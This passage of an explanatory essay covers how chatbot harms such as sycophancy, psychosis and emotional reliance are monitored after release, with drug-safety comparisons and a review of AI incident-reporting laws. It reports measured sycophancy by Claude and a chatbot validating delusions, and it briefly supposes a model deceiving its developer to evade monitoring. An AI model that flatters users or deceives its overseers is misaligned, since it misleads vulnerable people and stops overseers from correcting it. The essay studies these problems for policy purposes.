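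News reports are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the American cases in the OECD's database of AI incidents. It found eight cases matching its descriptions of chatbots and self-harm in 2024, and 77 in 2025. Harm may have become more common, but chatbots also had more users and got more attention from journalists in 2025.

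*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator. A similar scheme for chatbots would let families report problems outside the company and let a regulator notice when several hospitals had seen the same problem. The regulator could not reliably estimate how common a problem is from these reports, because their number depends on how many people know about the scheme.

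### Why a count does not show the cause

Some of the 700 people per million who show signs of psychosis may have been ill anyway, as with cases in a test before release. The chatbot could even be helping, because 800 people per million might have shown signs without it.

Drug monitoring can have the same weakness. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies of medicines and vaccines already in use, none of which had a comparison group. In one study of a drug for a gastrointestinal condition, 40% of patients had some medical problem, but the study could not show whether the drug had raised that rate.

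A holdout group solves most of this problem. Without one, a developer can sometimes compare groups of people who received a change on different dates. Suppose it introduced a longer memory in one country in April and in another in July. If signs of distress rose in each country soon after the feature arrived there, the feature would be a more plausible cause than if they rose in both countries in April. This evidence would still be weaker than a randomised comparison, because something else might have happened in each country around the time the feature arrived.

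### From a warning to a changed model

A signal is useful only if it leads to a decision. The developer first has to have clinicians read a sample of the conversations to check that the problem is real. Next, it can look for the version in which the problem began and write a test that reproduces the problem. Staff can change a system prompt within hours while they prepare new training data. Once the repaired model is in use, they need to repeat the original measurement.

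Anthropic measured sycophancy in users' conversations with Claude for a 2026 study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. It sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept one per user (about 639,000), and selected those in which people wanted personal advice. A classifier then assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, gave praise only when deserved, and spoke frankly.

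Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic made new training data about relationship advice for Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving such advice and also improved on other subjects.

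This is a good example of monitoring leading to a measurable change, but it doesn't show that anyone's relationship went better as a result. Anthropic designed the measurement and the training, so part of the improvement could come from a model learning to avoid what the classifier labels as flattery. Interviewing users a few months later could help settle both questions.

OpenAI took longer to respond to the emails of March 2025. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions, and in October it updated the model to help it recognise distress. The company had to develop ways of measuring the problem during those months, so a similar warning should now take less time to investigate.

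OpenAI has since started using "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over many messages. These would be well suited to slow-onset harm, but OpenAI has limited them to self-harm and harm to others. It names biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions and does not mention emotional reliance. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also announced a feature for adults to name a trusted contact. That could help in a crisis, since friends and relatives often see problems that the user does not.

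### How long it takes to discover a drug's risks

Medicines can have safety problems that careful testing before approval misses. Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Their 2017 abstract appears in katheride's library post *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. By early 2017, the FDA had acted on safety problems with 71 of the products (32%) by withdrawing them, issuing a safety communication or adding its most serious kind of warning. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

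Safety problems were almost twice as frequent among treatments approved close to the FDA's review deadline, which fits the earlier research on drug deadlines. They were nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric treatments. The drugs also differed in other ways, so neither comparison proves a cause.

Cancer drugs approved on early evidence through the FDA's accelerated approval programme had a shorter median delay. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs later received a safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. Most of these actions were new warnings and precautions, a milder category that Downing and colleagues did not count, so the two delays are not directly comparable.

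At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, a company would release about 22 versions of a chatbot in 4.2 years. If its monitoring took that long, it would usually learn about a harm well after it had replaced the version responsible.

AI developers have some advantages over drug companies. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and the developer can search their conversations the next day. But it is hard to connect what happens in a conversation with what happens to the person. A doctor usually knows which drug a patient takes and can see how the patient is doing. A psychiatrist may not know which chatbot a patient used, let alone which version, and the developer doesn't know that the patient is in hospital. It would help if users could download a dated list of the versions they had used and show it to their doctor.

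### Which harms the law makes companies report

Legal duties can influence which harms companies search for, as they did with child exploitation material at OpenAI. The reporting laws for the most capable AI models mainly cover sudden catastrophes.

The European Union's AI Act covers harm to individuals best. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to track and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health. The EU's Code of Practice, which also set the 20-day testing standard, specifies that health includes mental health. Signatories should send a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health.

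A single psychiatric hospitalisation could therefore require a report, if the developer learns about it and has reason to connect it with the model. Emotional reliance may never require one, because someone who gradually loses touch with friends may not have suffered serious harm to health in the legal sense, and the incident has no specific date. The Code also calls for monitoring after release, but mainly of the systemic risks that the developer has identified.

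California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law centers on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. If 60 people died by suicide after separate conversations with the same chatbot, their deaths would not meet the definition. By contrast, if a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring and this greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, the developer could have to file a report before anyone was hurt.

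New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on catastrophes but gives large developers only 72 hours to report. The shorter deadline doesn't help with harms the law doesn't cover. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company whose framework leaves out emotional reliance could pass without having measured it.

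California's SB 243 comes closest to the subject because it covers companion chatbots, and its definition may be broad enough to include some general-purpose chatbots. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

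That number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are suicidal, because the chatbot has more users, or because its classifier has become better at recognising them. A company that misses most suicidal users would report few referrals and might look safer than a careful competitor. The report would be more useful if it also gave the number of users and the classifier's error rates.

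The table applies these laws to five examples. It leaves out Illinois, whose main addition is the audit.

| What happens | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | SB 243 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills 200 people | Report | Report within 15 days | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| A user dies by suicide after months of conversations | Report within 10 days if the developer knows the model was involved | No report | No report of the death; any crisis referral goes into the yearly total | No report |
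| A chatbot reinforces a delusion and the user goes to hospital | Report within 15 days on the same condition | No report | No report | No report |
| A million users become slightly lonelier | Probably no report | No report | No report | No report |
| Users gradually lose skills at work | Probably no report | No report | No report | No report |

The harms in the last two rows don't fit laws based on incidents, because they don't happen on a particular date and no individual case looks serious. A law could instead require large chatbot companies to publish comparable rates every quarter. It could also make them notify a regulator when users of a new version do worse than a comparison group by more than a set amount. This would take more work than filing incident reports, but companies already collect much of the data when they test and monitor their products.

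### Privacy and self-monitoring

Detecting a slow harm usually requires connecting one person's conversations over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions. They used rated conversations to measure a year-long trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Both restrictions protect users but make emotional reliance harder to detect.

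Monitoring can also change what people are willing to say. Someone who expects a message about suicide to trigger an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot and not tell anyone else either. An error-prone classifier would also raise many alerts about people who were never in danger.

A cohort of volunteers is a reasonable compromise for research on slow harms. The developer could score their conversations each week for signs of harms such as dependence, keep the scores and delete the text. Volunteers could see what the developer holds about them and leave at any time. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the developer would still need anonymous summaries of everyone else's use.

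The company doing the monitoring has an interest in the result. It decides what counts as distress, has the only complete set of conversations and earns more when people keep coming back. Futurism, citing Wired, noted that OpenAI relied on its own benchmarks to show that GPT-5 was safer. Georgetown Law questioned how independent OpenAI's clinical advisers were and whether they could change a decision that affected revenue.

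Self-monitoring can still produce unflattering results. Anthropic staff helped write the study showing that users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, and that these had become more common around the time of an Anthropic release. Outsiders could not have discovered either fact without access to the data. They also can't know what other companies have found and not published.

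Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities. The data would include borderline cases, in which someone used a chatbot in a worrying way but had no reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so other companies could take the same measurements.

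An outside auditor could go further by running one set of classifiers at several companies, with clinicians checking a sample of the results. No company could then choose a definition that made its own product look safe. The auditor would need funding from someone other than the companies, since financial ties are common in this field. Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, two of the researchers who analysed the 185 reports of harm, declare OpenAI funding for other mental health research. OpenAI had no role in the analysis of those reports, but a regulator choosing an auditor would have to ask about such ties.
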